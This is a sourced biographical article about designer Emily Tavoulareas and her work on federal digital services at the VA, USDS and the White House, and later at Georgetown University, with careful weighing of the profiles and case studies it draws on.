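# Emily Tavoulareas: from the U.S. Digital Service and the White House to Georgetown University

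## Education, early career and the start of federal digital services

Emily Tavoulareas is an American designer and technologist who works on how governments build and use digital services. She graduated from William & Mary, a public university in Virginia, in 2004, and by December 2012 she was working at a creative agency in Washington. She worked for the federal government from 2013 to 2018, first at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and other benefits to veterans, and then at the White House, as a senior policy advisor to the U.S. chief technology officer (CTO). At the VA she was a founding member of the first agency-based team of the U.S. Digital Service (USDS), a technology unit in the Executive Office of the President. She later moved to Georgetown University, where she held a fellowship and then managed a programme on technology and society. FWD50,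 a digital-government conference, introduces her on its speaker page, *Emily Tavoulareas*, as an independent researcher and the curator of an oral history of how USDS began.

Most of the sources for Tavoulareas's career are short, undated profiles with her name as the title. Speakers and fellows usually write such profiles themselves, and the wording here suggests that she did. The Siegel Family Endowment (a New York foundation), the Belfer Center (a research centre at Harvard) and New America (a Washington think tank) all printed nearly the same sentences about her federal work. The Siegel page names Georgetown's Beeck Center, where she was a fellow, above an older text that describes her as still building her own venture and teaching at Columbia University. On the Belfer page, the same text has a new ending that mentions the fellowship. The dates all three give for her federal work, 2013–2018,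 therefore come from one statement, probably hers. There is no reason to doubt the dates, since people generally know where they have worked. The profiles are weaker evidence of how much she contributed to her teams' achievements.

They also differ on her part in starting the VA team. Personal Democracy, which ran conferences on technology and politics, headed its page "Co-Founder" but called her a "Founding Member" in the first sentence. Siegel, Belfer and New America credit her with "co-founding" the team. Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy and the online publication Tech Policy Press call her a "founding member". A founding member belongs to a team from the start but, unlike a co-founder, may have joined after someone else secured the money and permission for it. All of these accounts are consistent with her being a founding member.

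### Education and first jobs

Tavoulareas was in William & Mary's class of 2004, according to *How Technology Policy Can Address Human Needs*, a university news article about a later visit to the campus. She gives the same year in the university's *Democracy Initiative Podcast*, which she hosted, and the page for the series lists her major as government and international affairs. She also has a master's degree in international affairs from American University in Washington, according to the Siegel Family Endowment, which gives no year. She may have earned it before her first job or between two of the early ones.

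Personal Democracy has the fullest account of those jobs, listing them in order but without dates. Tavoulareas began in international development, designing and running a social entrepreneurship programme for young women in Saudi Arabia. (Social entrepreneurship means starting a commercial or charitable venture mainly to address a social problem.) She also trained leaders of non-profit organisations in the Middle East to use digital media. Personal Democracy doesn't name the employer or give the number of participants for either job, which makes both hard to check. William & Mary's summary of this period, that she started out "bringing technology to underdeveloped countries", loosely fits the media training but hardly fits the Saudi programme, which was about entrepreneurship and took place in a wealthy country.

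From there she went to Ashoka Changemakers, part of an international non-profit organisation that supports social entrepreneurs. Her job was to map networks of entrepreneurs, funders and influential people around the world and connect them. Ashoka Changemakers still does similar work through "challenges", which bring people with a promising local project together with peers and partners who can help it grow. It presents them as collaborative programmes more than competitions.

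No source dates the Ashoka job either, but a profile on the World Bank's blog suggests when her digital work began. According to the profile, written when Tavoulareas was Senior Digital Advisor at the VA, she had spent "more than seven years" using digital technologies to reach and organise communities. She joined the VA in 2013, and the profile does not mention USDS, whose first people reached the department in early 2015, so it probably dates from 2013 or 2014. That would put the start of her digital work in about 2006 or 2007, within a few years of her graduation.

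### iStrategyLabs and the White House codeathon

Her last job before government was at iStrategyLabs, a small Washington agency that made digital products and campaigns for clients. According to the World Bank profile, her title was Creative Strategist and the agency specialised in products that linked online activity to events in the physical world. It also organised public events, including Washington's first Social Media Week, which the careers site CareerProfiles described as a week of free panels, talks and parties for people in fields from health care to fashion. Tavoulareas helped with the 2013 edition and with DC Week 2012, another gathering for the city's digital businesses.

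This is the only early job that an independent source dates. In September 2012 the White House (2012) announced a challenge to create an app that promoted civic education or inspired girls to become leaders. The challenge was part of the Equal Futures Partnership, a group of countries that had pledged to expand the role of women and girls in public life and the economy. To help entrants, the White House held its first "codeathon", a session where programmers and designers work together on early versions of software, on 17 December 2012. The official account, *First-ever White House Codeathon targets Apps for Equal Futures*, lists Tavoulareas, "Creative Strategist at iStrategyLabs", as one of five guest speakers and facilitators.

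Seventeen girls from the Girl Scouts and two other organisations worked that day with nineteen women who were coders or designers, and one man. They came up with nine ideas for apps. One would let girls running for office at school share their speeches and posters with other candidates. Another would show, step by step, how particular women had made their political careers. These were sketches and first designs, and the finished apps were due in January. The trade publication FedScoop also named Tavoulareas, but its report follows the White House post so closely that it adds little independent confirmation.

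The codeathon is a small example of civic tech, which uses technology and design to improve public services and people's dealings with government. In 2012 much of that work happened through contests and volunteer events, where outsiders built something and offered it to the public or to an agency. Todd Park, then the U.S. CTO, was another of the five speakers, and ten months later he was recruiting outside engineers for a far larger job.

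### HealthCare.gov and the creation of USDS

HealthCare.gov is the website where people buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 if their state has not set up its own marketplace. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was responsible for building it, mostly through contractors. It opened on 1 October 2013 and failed almost at once. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's internal watchdog, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for a case study of the failure. Outages began within two hours. The site had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times the number officials expected, and by the end of the day six people had applied and chosen a plan.

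Heavy traffic was only one of the site's problems. Every visitor had to pass through a single system that created accounts and checked identities. QSSI, the contractor that built it, believed that people would be able to look at insurance plans without an account, so it planned for too few users. The backlog in that system also kept programmers from reaching faults in later parts of the site. Each contractor could monitor only its own systems, and no person or team could see the whole site. Less than a week before the launch, CMS officials found that the site could handle far fewer users than planned and had the hosting company double its capacity in three days, but the site still failed.

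The Inspector General's office considered the lack of clear leadership the most serious cause. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, focused on the contracts. According to GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014), CMS ordered the work before it knew how many states the site would serve or how many people might enrol. It also agreed to pay the contractors' allowable costs whether or not they finished. Between September 2011 and February 2014, the sum committed to the main system rose from $56 million to more than $209 million. CMS postponed a readiness review from March to September 2013, weeks before the launch, and then opened the site without verifying that it met its performance requirements.

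The repair took about two months. Park assembled a group of engineers and managers from technology companies, who worked beside CMS staff and the existing contractors. Managers assigned tasks by skill, regardless of employer, and gradually brought the work together in one command centre. The team decided to fix the existing code instead of starting again, and CMS bought the monitoring tools it had lacked. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan. One CMS official told the Inspector General's office that the agency had needed "an organizational surge" more than a technological one.

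The Obama administration built on this rescue by creating a permanent unit, USDS. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) announced it on 11 August 2014, with Mikey Dickerson, an engineer from the repair team, as its head. According to *White House formally launches U.S. Digital Service* (2014), on the technology blog E Pluribus Unum, it was to have about 25 people in the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. Its job was to set standards for online services, find technology that several agencies could share, help agencies improve their services, and hold them accountable for results. Britain already had a similar unit, the Government Digital Service, which had brought private-sector methods into government, according to the World Bank's *What exactly is the US Government's Digital Services Playbook?* (2014). In January 2025, the second Trump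 administration renamed USDS the U.S. DOGE Service.

Matt Cutts, who led the U.S. Digital Service (USDS) in 2018, said that HealthCare.gov showed that important decisions need someone in the room who understands the technology. He was speaking to the political scientist Henry Farrell in *This simple technological fix helped veterans get health benefits* (2018). Cutts also thought the unit did useful work when it joined a project early, before there was an emergency. In an account of its first ten years, USDS traced its origin to a crisis response team and described a later role as a long-term partner of more than 30 agencies.

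### Human-centered design and the usual way of buying software

USDS also set out to change how agencies decide what to build. Officials usually list everything a system must do, invite companies to bid, and sign a contract with one of them. The agency then checks the company's work against the list. This gives officials a clear basis for comparing bids and refusing bad work. But a system can meet every requirement on the list and still leave people unable to fill in a form, and those people may not see it until it is nearly finished and expensive to change.

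Human-centered design starts with that person. Designers interview and observe people who use the service, including those who give up on it. They make a prototype, sometimes just a few linked screens, and watch people try to complete a task with it. Then they revise the design and test it again. Many of the requirements come out of this research, so the contract has to allow them to change. Human-centered design therefore works well with "agile" development, in which programmers deliver software in small working pieces and adjust the plan after each one. But an agile team can work for years without talking to a user, so the two are separate practices.

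On the day it announced USDS, the White House published two guides meant to make this way of working normal. The Digital Services Playbook set out 13 practices for building a service. The TechFAR Handbook dealt with the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for government purchasing. The handbook's premise was that the rules already allowed agencies to buy software in stages, and that officials were reading them too rigidly.

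HealthCare.gov is an awkward example to use in favor of the new method, because CMS kept changing the requirements well into 2013 rather than fixing them too early. GAO also found that CMS staff had adopted an incremental approach to development that was new to the agency. GAO wanted firmer planning and oversight, which can be reconciled with what USDS was recommending, even though it sounds like the opposite. Revising a design as you go works only if someone tests each version and has the authority to act on the results, and CMS had too little testing and too little of that authority.

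The account system is a better argument for human-centered design. CMS made people register before they could see what insurance would cost, and a handful of tests with ordinary shoppers would probably have shown that people wanted to look first. In October, after the launch, CMS changed course and put up a temporary tool for viewing plans without an account, and it later commissioned a permanent one. Such tests would not have shown QSSI how many users to prepare for, though, because that depended on engineering and on communication between contractors.

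Tavoulareas told William & Mary students that her team's aim at the VA was to "understand what people need, and then get it to them". She said this approach was one of the team's most powerful contributions, more so than the technology it eventually proposed. Her interest in it probably predates USDS. She joined the VA the year before USDS existed, and the World Bank's profile from her early time there describes her as often talking about "user-centered design", good governance and open data.

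## Work at Veterans Affairs and the White House, 2013 to 2018

Tavoulareas's first post at the VA was Senior Digital Advisor. According to the World Bank profile, her job was to bring good digital practice to the department's communication with the public and to create digital products based on data. By the spring of 2014, her work was closer to service design. She was then at the VA Center for Innovation, a team that had been testing new approaches to the department's problems since 2011.

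### The design pilot and the "21st Century VA" booklet

That spring the VA Center for Innovation ran a small pilot of human-centered design. Its report on the pilot, *Toward a Veteran-Centered VA* (2014), lists Tavoulareas as "Portfolio Lead, Strategic Engagement" and one of four people on the project team. Mollie Ruskin, a Presidential Innovation Fellow, led the work. The fellowship was a federal programme that brought technologists and entrepreneurs into agencies for limited terms.

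Over three weeks, the researchers met 44 veterans in eight states and Washington, D.C. They interviewed people at home, at work and in social settings, and watched some of them try to use the VA's existing digital services. They used this research to make "journey maps", which show each step a person takes to get a service and where it goes well or badly. They also wrote "personas", fictional users based on the habits and needs of several real ones. The pilot covered only the research stage of a design process, so the team did not build or test a new service.

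Most of the veterans were happy with the quality of the VA's services but frustrated by how hard it was to get them. They complained of unanswered phones, long waits and confusing websites, and a single bad experience could put someone off the VA for a long time. The team found its interviewees through organisations, community groups and informal contacts, so the sample can't show how common these complaints were. The report reasonably presents such interviews as a complement to large surveys. Its conclusion that the method would be useful across the VA is weaker, because the office that ran the pilot was also judging it and had not yet used the research to improve a service.

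Even so, consulting 44 users was unusual. Marina Nitze, then known as Marina Martin, was the VA's CTO from July 2013 to January 2017, according to Rosenfeld Media's *Marina Martin*. In Statecraft's interview *How to Salvage the VA*, she recalled that people at the department thought it was illegal to talk to more than nine veterans. They were misreading the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to get clearance before surveying the public. USDS later persuaded the Office of Management and Budget to publish a memo explaining that the law did not cover design research.

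Tavoulareas's profiles credit her with "piloting and scaling" human-centered design at the Center. The project report confirms the piloting, but much of the scaling seems to have come later, when the VA's Veterans Experience Office built its own design practice. According to a General Services Administration account, an early step in that office's work came out of a partnership with the Presidential Innovation Fellows.

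Nitze also drew on Tavoulareas and her colleagues for a broader plan. Nitze had arrived with no staff, budget or formal authority. She found sympathetic people in the department, including Tavoulareas and others at the Center for Innovation, and several fellows, including Ruskin and Charles Worthington. They worked out their ideas on sticky notes in a borrowed room and turned them into a booklet, "A 21st Century VA", within a few months. The main source for the plan, and for much of the team's later history, is the Belfer Center's *Improving Veterans’ Digital Experience Across Presidential Administrations*, a case study that Nick Sinai and three co-authors published in August 2020.

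The booklet proposed that the VA use human-centered design to build a website where veterans could find the information they needed and do all their business with the department. Nitze spent almost a whole pay cheque on printing and handed out copies wherever she could. She gave one to Sloan Gibson, the new deputy secretary, in a lift on his first day. Within a week he had told her to carry out the plan.

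The case study is a friendly account. Sinai and Nitze wrote a book together, *Hack Your Bureaucracy*. Students in a class Sinai taught worked with Worthington's office at the VA, and one group described the work in Innovate Government's *Hacking the Bureaucracy to Help Veterans*. Tavoulareas is a former non-resident fellow of the Belfer Center, which published the case study, according to her profile there. The interviews it cites are with Nitze, Worthington and an official in the Trump White House. The study is therefore a good source for the order of events but a weaker one for the team's quarrels with other VA offices.

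### Setting up the Digital Service at VA

To carry out the plan, Nitze needed people who could design and build software, and finding them took most of a year. She and Erie Meyer of USDS put together a budget, but the VA's normal hiring process did not produce the right candidates. Mina Hsiang, a later head of USDS, told the Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, that federal personnel staff with no special knowledge of the job usually search each CV for words from the job description, so an applicant who pastes in the whole description will probably get through.

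Nitze instead used Schedule A, a special hiring authority that let engineers assess other engineers' applications. FCW's *Marina Martin* (2014), an interview from that December, reports that she was offering founding members two-year appointments, with a possible four-year extension, at GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

The first six arrived in early 2015 and formed the department's USDS team, the Digital Service at VA (DSVA). FedScoop later reported that the VA had hired nine specialists, had another on loan from Google, and wanted 25 by the end of the year. The department was recovering from a scandal over manipulated patient appointment records. Its new secretary, former Procter & Gamble head Robert McDonald, was reorganising it and supported the team.

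Tavoulareas helped plan the team, but Nitze and Meyer secured its funding and Nitze recruited its members, so "founding member" describes her better than "co-founder". The date of her move from the Center for Innovation to DSVA is not on record.

In the summer of 2015 the team began building Vets.gov, the website the booklet had called for. The VA already had 514 public-facing websites, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Simplifying Veteran-facing Services with Vets.gov*, and veterans needed several logins to use them. DSVA wanted to run the new site on a commercial cloud service, but VA policy did not allow it. Nitze heard the objection that the department's investigators, who were used to seizing physical computers, could not put the cloud in an evidence bag. She and a colleague, Shawn Arnwine, worked with the VA's Inspector General that autumn to change the policy.

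Vets.gov opened on 11 November 2015 with information about disability and education benefits, a directory of VA facilities and a tool for comparing education benefits at different schools. The team had kept the site small so that they could improve it as people used it. DSVA also made software for VA staff. Haley Van Dyck, a co-founder of USDS, told the news site NationSwell about one product, Caseflow, which the team designed with the employees who decide veterans' cases.

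### The health care application

The team's biggest early success was a new version of Form 10-10EZ, the application for VA health care. The old online form was a PDF that worked only in Adobe Acrobat, and Internet Explorer was the only browser that opened PDFs in Acrobat by default. The form also required a particular version of Acrobat. Cutts, the USDS head, told Farrell that the error message instructed people to update Acrobat when they needed an older version.

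USDS estimated from browser usage figures that 70% of visitors saw an error. The Belfer Center study gives a higher figure, with more than 80% using technology too new for the form. Neither source explains the difference, but on both estimates most people could not start the form.

Only about 8% of applications since 2012 had come in online. Nitze told Statecraft that officials took the low numbers as proof that veterans did not use the internet. She also recalled that only eight veterans had ever used the online form. That can't be right, because according to other figures there were tens of thousands of online applications in 2015 alone. She may have been thinking of the 8%.

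To find out what was going wrong, DSVA's researchers watched veterans try to apply. One veteran, Dominic, was homeless and unemployed, and had written to President Obama about his difficulties. According to Nitze, he tried twelve times while her colleagues filmed him. The website would not open. At a library he got one page to load, but not the next. When he called, the VA hung up on him. He was eligible for care the whole time. The researchers then gave him a prototype of the new form, and he said he would use it "over anything VA had to offer".

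The team cut the film to two and a half minutes. It was useful because it let officials see a capable, persistent person fail at a task they had assumed he didn't want to do online. Dominic's experience couldn't show how many veterans had the same trouble, and he wasn't a random choice, since he had already complained to the president. The browser figures were the evidence of how widespread the problem was.

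The VA was also under pressure to act. Its Inspector General had found a backlog of more than 800,000 health care applications, many of them from people who had since died. The department planned to deal with it by requiring overtime from the staff who typed applications into the system. Nitze proposed piloting a working web form alongside the overtime. Officials could accept the pilot because it carried little risk.

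DSVA built the form with the VA's Health Eligibility Center, according to Digital Government Hub's *Introducing a new digital application for health care at VA*, a summary of the launch announcement. The form went live on 30 June 2016 and worked on phones and with the screen readers that blind veterans use.

Online applications doubled overnight and soon passed 500 a day. The older system that processed them made frequent errors, and staff often had to intervene manually. They had managed this when few applications came in online, but could not keep up with hundreds a day. DSVA and the team running the back-end system disagreed about what to do, and Nitze refused an order to turn off the new form. The two teams resolved the main problems after a few hectic weeks.

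Sinai and his co-authors tell this story from DSVA's side. The back-end staff had to clean up the errors, and their request for a pause while they repaired the system was not obviously unreasonable. DSVA also had some warning, since the backlog that helped justify the new form was a sign that the VA had trouble processing applications. But a pause would have sent veterans back to a form that most of them could not open.

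### Online applications before and after the launch

According to the Belfer Center study, online applications totaled more than 120,000 in the first four months, compared with 52,000 in all of 2015. The monthly average rose from about 4,300 to about 30,000, a sevenfold increase. The U.S. Digital Service published different numbers, and all of these figures are easier to compare as daily averages.

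| Period | Online applications | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 52,000 | about 140 | Belfer Center |
| 2015 | 10% of 582,000, or about 58,000 | about 160 | U.S. Digital Service |
| Before the launch, dates not given | not given | 62 | U.S. Digital Service |
| First 60 days of the new form | 41,000 | about 680 | U.S. Digital Service |
| First four months of the new form | more than 120,000 | about 1,000 | Belfer Center |

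The figure of 62 applications a day is inconsistent with the others, because it comes to about 23,000 a year, less than half of either total for 2015. USDS used it to report an eightfold increase, from 62 a day to more than 500. Measured against the annual totals, the increase was fourfold to sevenfold. The two figures for the new form are compatible if use kept growing after the first 60 days.

None of this shows how many more veterans applied for health care. The VA received 582,000 applications by all routes in 2015, or about 48,500 a month, so the 30,000 people a month who used the new form might all have applied on paper without it. Ruling that out would require the total for the months after the launch, which neither source gives. Publicity for the new form, or news coverage of the backlog, may also have raised demand. The sources do not report how many of these applicants the VA accepted.

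Cutts's figures on waiting times are better evidence that the form helped people. In 2018 he said that applicants using the paper form had waited 137 days on average, while half of those using the new one learned within ten minutes whether they were eligible. So even veterans who switched from paper could have gained a great deal. But Cutts did not say how long the other half waited, and their applications were probably the harder cases.

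### Tavoulareas's part in the application and the refugee project

Personal Democracy published the strongest claim about Tavoulareas's role, that she "led the development" of the new application. She probably supplied the wording, and no independent source confirms the claim. The Belfer Center study and USDS both credit the application to the DSVA team. The study names her in the early planning and again in the events of 2017, but not in its passage on the application. Digital Government Hub lists the launch announcement under Mary Ann Brody's name, and the study identifies Stacey Langer as product lead for Vets.gov as a whole.

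The claim is still plausible. Tavoulareas worked on product management and service design at DSVA, and a product manager can lead one application while someone else runs the whole website. Official accounts of government projects also often leave out staff at her level. It is safe to say that she was on the team that built the form and probably had a senior role.

According to the same profile, she worked on "mapping the refugee process" with USDS. President Obama had raised the limit on refugee admissions to 85,000 for the year ending in September 2016, and USDS helped the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security speed up the process without weakening security checks. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Reducing Inefficiency in the Refugee Admission Process*, the main obstacle was that an officer had to stamp each approved case in ink where the paper file was kept. A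 case could wait up to eight weeks for an officer to return there. From June 2016 officers could approve cases online, and by the end of September they had done so for 11,571 people.

The journalist Lauren Smiley profiled the project that November in *Dispatch From The U.S.D.S* (2016). She credits a process engineer, Chase Kimball, with dividing the admissions process into 12 steps so that agencies could see how many people were at each one. She names six other members of USDS but not Tavoulareas, who may have worked on an earlier or smaller piece of the mapping.

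### The change of administration in 2017

Nitze was a political appointee, so she had to leave when President Obama did, in January 2017. Before leaving, she made Langer the director of DSVA and began promoting Worthington as the next CTO. She also met officials from the incoming administration and talked more about serving veterans and saving money than about the team's methods. She estimated that they could save a billion dollars a year in technology costs.

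The team's more immediate problem was inside the VA, where some officials wanted to get rid of DSVA and others tried to reverse decisions it had won under Obama. Tavoulareas and other members of the team moved into Nitze's old office, in the secretary's suite, so that the new leaders would keep seeing them. They met the transition team before DSVA's opponents could make their case, and explained what DSVA had achieved. They also had to argue again over issues they thought they had settled. This is the most specific account of Tavoulareas's work at DSVA, and she is the only person it names among those who moved into the office.

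DSVA survived, with help from the White House. Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, ran the new Office of American Innovation, and in late March he told USDS staff that the White House supported their work. Worthington became CTO in May. It is hard to say how much the team's efforts inside the VA helped, since Kushner's support might have been enough without them. Matt Lira, the Trump White House official whom Sinai and his co-authors interviewed, thought early backing from the top was critical.

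In November 2018 the VA relaunched its main site, VA.gov, using Vets.gov as the basis, and online health care applications rose by a further 52% in the following months. DSVA's charter expired in 2019, and the VA moved its staff into the CTO's office amid conflict between the department's leaders and USDS, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Looking for ‘balance,’ U.S. Digital Service team adapts to changes at VA* (2020).

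### The White House post

By then Tavoulareas had moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office gives the president scientific and technical advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017). Personal Democracy announced that she would join OSTP "in June" as a senior advisor on digital government, but its page doesn't give the year. The year was most likely 2017, because she was still at DSVA early that year and left government in 2018. June 2018 is possible, but she would then have held the job for only about six months.

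Later profiles, including the McCourt School's, list her as Senior Policy Advisor to the U.S. CTO, but the government had no confirmed CTO for most or all of her time there. Megan Smith, who held the post under Obama, was still in it on 5 January 2017, the date of Holdren and Smith's *Exit Memo* (2017). After she left, the post was vacant until August 2019, when Michael Kratsios, who had been running the office as deputy CTO, filled it. The title therefore probably describes Tavoulareas's place in the CTO's office. No public account describes what she worked on there beyond the subject of digital government.

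## The Beeck Center fellowship and other university posts

After leaving the White House in 2018, Tavoulareas split her time between advising organisations on improving their services, working to start her own venture and teaching at Columbia University. According to her New America profile, she also did contract work for New America CA, the think tank's California branch. By September 2020 she had a fellowship at Georgetown University's Beeck Center for Social Impact + Innovation, and most of her university work since then has been at Georgetown.

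### The Beeck Center and its fellows

The Beeck Center opened in February 2014. According to its report *A Decade of Impact*, the Beeck family and Georgetown's provost, Robert Groves, wanted a centre that would not belong to any one school or subject. Its early projects included impact investing, which seeks a social benefit as well as a financial return. In 2019 it moved into data and digital government, and it now mainly helps state and local governments deliver benefits such as food assistance and unemployment insurance.

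Fellows at the centre are mostly experienced practitioners who lead projects, often with help from student analysts. In February 2020, for example, the Beeck Center (2020) announced a study of how technology could help people apply for public benefits, with a grant from the Gates Foundation. Chad Smith and Sara Soka, the two fellows who led it, set out to map the organisations already working on the problem, find the gaps and recommend where to put more money. The result was Smith and Soka's *Technology, Data, and Design-Enabled Approaches* (2020), a survey of existing tools that they updated during the year.

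Tavoulareas was a fellow at the Beeck Center, where some of her colleagues were senior fellows. The centre's staff directory now lists her under "Past Fellows". She never ran the centre. Nate Wong became interim executive director in July 2019, and Cori Zarek, a former deputy U.S. CTO, took over in 2021. Zarek left for USDS in summer 2022. Lynn Overmann, who had also worked at USDS, succeeded her in March 2023, according to StateScoop's *Former White House digital service adviser picked to lead Beeck Center*.

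The exact dates of the fellowship are not on record. Tavoulareas probably did not start before 2019, when the centre began its digital work. She was a fellow by 22 September 2020 and still held the post in November 2021. The fellowship probably ended in 2022, because by then she had a larger job at Georgetown.

*Building the foundation*, the Beeck Center's history of its first ten years, credits the centre's reputation in benefits and service delivery to the research and expertise of four people, including Tavoulareas. That may be accurate for work she did without a byline, but Smith and Soka wrote the main benefits report, and a course is the best-documented product of her own fellowship.

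### Digital Fundamentals for Public Impact

Tavoulareas worked with Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy to develop courses on technology. In 2021, Beeck Center fellows offered advice sessions at a civic tech conference. Hers were on teaching digital basics to policy students and bringing working technologists into universities to teach.

That May she announced Digital Fundamentals for Public Impact, a course for people working in or with government. In *Launching Digital Fundamentals for Public Impact* (2021), she used the pandemic to argue that even policies that seemed unrelated to technology depended on it. Unemployment websites had crashed as people lost their jobs, and badly designed technology had slowed vaccine distribution in several countries. She wanted officials to know enough to work with engineers, but did not think they had to become engineers themselves.

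The course ran online over four weekends, from 9 July to 1 August 2021. It had 36 hours of classes and cost $3,200, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Digital Fundamentals for Public Impact*. The published *course outline* gives the plan:

- The first weekend introduced the vocabulary and history of digital technology, including the difference between modern systems and "legacy" ones, which are old but still in use.
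- The second covered how a team designs and builds a digital product, and why it needs a product manager.
- The third was about servers, databases and security. Students learned the difference between authentication, which checks who a user is, and authorisation, which determines what that user may do. They also discussed which problems machine learning can realistically solve.
- The last weekend dealt with government: why an agency can't simply copy a private company, how projects go wrong and how to prevent it.

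An official with this training might have questioned the single account system that held up HealthCare.gov.

Tavoulareas's role in the course is better documented than her role in most of her federal work. The McCourt School named her as the faculty member leading its design and delivery. Georgetown University's *Digital fundamentals*, a site that offers the course outline to other teachers, also credits her with leading the effort and bringing the instructors together. The instructors, who helped design the content they taught, included Mikey Dickerson, the first head of USDS, and Cyd Harrell, who wrote a guide to civic tech.

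Tavoulareas reviewed the course that September in *Teaching Digital Fundamentals* (2021). The students came from every level of government and from companies, non-profits and multinational organisations. They most valued it when instructors left their prepared material and answered hard questions frankly, especially about how governments buy technology. Discussions became so candid that the instructors stopped recording many of them. Students also liked that no companies were trying to sell them anything.

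About half the class already had experience with data or technology, including three engineers, two designers and two product managers. Tavoulareas took their approval as a sign that the course was useful even to specialists. Their presence could also mean that the course had trouble reaching its intended audience, officials with little technical knowledge. She wrote that teaching on Zoom had kept the price down, but $3,200 was still a lot for anyone whose employer wouldn't pay. Her review drew on feedback students gave during the course, so it could not show whether they made better decisions at work afterwards.

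She was already planning another version, but the course may have run only once. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic tech projects, lists the course as "put to rest" in its entry *Digital Fundamentals for Public Impact*.

### The Harvard and Siegel fellowships

Tavoulareas held two other fellowships around this time, in addition to her work at Georgetown. In September 2020 Harvard's Belfer Center named her one of five new non-resident fellows in its Technology and Public Purpose Project, which worked on making new technologies serve the public good. The announcement, *Senior Tech Leaders Join Harvard Kennedy School's Technology and Public Purpose Project*, was for the 2020–21 academic year, but she still listed the fellowship in September 2021. Nick Sinai joined in the same group, a month after the Belfer Center published his case study of the VA team.

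The second was at the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation that funds work on technology and society. In November 2021 it announced its first eight research fellows, who would take part in seminars, hold events and publish their findings (Siegel Family Endowment, 2021). Each fellow came from an institution that the foundation already funded, and that institution made the selection, so Tavoulareas's place reflects the Beeck Center's opinion of her.

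Tavoulareas has no known research output from either fellowship. Some profiles in the Siegel Family Endowment's *Meet Our 2021 Research Fellows* describe a project for the year. Michael Bernstein of Stanford, for example, planned to work on healthier designs for social media. Tavoulareas's profile only summarises her career.

### The Tech and Society Initiative

Her most senior university post was managing chair of Georgetown's Tech and Society Initiative, which she did not found. Groves already described the initiative as "growing" in a letter published in July 2019 (Beeck Center, 2019). The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, linked the initiative's launch to a network of universities formed in March 2019 to promote technology careers in the public interest.

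According to Georgetown Tech & Society, the initiative brings together ten existing university centres and programmes, finds where their interests overlap and creates ways for them to collaborate. Georgetown Tech & Society's *Contributing Programs* describes all ten, including the Beeck Center, the computer science department, the Ethics Lab, the law school's Center on Privacy & Technology, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which analyses how new technologies affect national security. The directors of many of these programmes sit on the initiative's steering committee.

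The initiative's members have their own leaders and raise their own money, so their achievements are not the initiative's. Its news page reports a $42 million grant to CSET and more than $11 million in gifts to the Beeck Center, but this funding is not evidence of what Tavoulareas did as managing chair.

She had the post by the first Tech and Society Week, which probably took place in 2022, since a student fellowship founded in 2020 was then entering its third year. Georgetown University's *Innovation, Policy and Ethics Topics of Inaugural Tech & Society Week* describes a programme of talks, workshops and social events across the campus. A researcher from the Massive Data Institute taught two days of workshops on statistical modelling with machine-learning software. The Beeck Center held a discussion on modernising Congress with the director of the House of Representatives' new digital service.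 Students from across the university also presented research on subjects from technology regulation to remote work.

The member programmes supplied much of the content, but Tavoulareas probably had a large part in organising the week. Tech Policy Press described her as the host of a later week, at which the publication's editor joined a panel of podcasters.

The initiative also has two fellowships. One, the Fritz Family Fellowship, supports students and researchers who study technology's effects on society. Katie Wells, a postdoctoral fellow, reported that food delivery drivers in Washington faced safety risks, unpredictable wages and unpaid work. The fellowship dates from 2020, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Fritz Family Fellowship at Georgetown University Tech & Society* (2025). Tavoulareas probably became managing chair after the fellowship began.

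Tavoulareas is more likely to have contributed to the Public Service Fellowship, which places technology scholars in government while they continue their research. The fellowship had just started when the first Tech and Society Week took place, and it fits her interest in bringing technical knowledge into public institutions. But Georgetown Tech & Society's *Public Service Fellowship* doesn't name its designer.

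Tavoulareas justified the initiative by arguing that technology affects every part of society, so its problems "cannot be understood, or managed, with a single perspective, skillset or discipline". The initiative's website has almost the same sentence, so this was also its official position. Her time at the VA supports the argument. Vets.gov needed designers and engineers, but also people who could change the department's cloud policy and find a legal way to hire specialists.

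It is less clear that linking university centres is a good way to combine disciplines. The VA team worked on one product and could see whether veterans were able to use it. Independent centres have less reason to change what they do after a week of shared events. Dewey Murdick, then the director of CSET, said programmes like the initiative helped his centre get its analysis to policymakers, but the university's account gives no example. New undergraduate programmes in technology and ethics may be a more lasting result of cooperation between departments, though crediting the managing chair with them would go too far.

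### Teaching from the VA work

Tavoulareas was an adjunct professor at Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs by September 2020 and at the McCourt School a year later. Public descriptions of these posts don't include her syllabuses, but her visit to William & Mary while she was managing chair gives an idea of how she teaches.

Tavoulareas spoke to master's students in a required course on applied ethics, using the VA as her main example. The students had spent the semester examining the values and sources of power behind public policy. She described starting with veterans' needs, which turned an apparently technical project into a question about whose needs an agency puts first. One student, Jennifer Hundley, said the discussion had challenged her idea of policy research and that she hoped to collect data more ethically in her own work. The university chose which reactions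 to publish, so they don't show how well the class went.

Tavoulareas also gave a public lecture, "Is There an App for That?", about how hard it is to make technology work in the public interest. Over lunch she advised campus leaders on getting different parts of a university to work together.

### Present position

Tavoulareas left the post of managing chair between May 2024 and April 2026. The McCourt School still gave her that title in late 2025, but its profile of her had hardly changed since May 2024 and was probably out of date. By April 2026, the initiative's staff list did not include her and showed Maggie Little, the founder of the Ethics Lab, as chair. Katie Evans, previously deputy director of the Center on Privacy & Technology, has since become managing director.

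She remains at Georgetown as an adjunct professor and researcher at the McCourt School, according to Tech Policy Press. Her subjects there include how different systems of government run their digital services. FWD50 describes her as an independent researcher, which fits a part-time post. She is also on the advisory boards of the Center on Privacy & Technology and the Public Tech Leadership Collaborative, a group that connects researchers with public officials.

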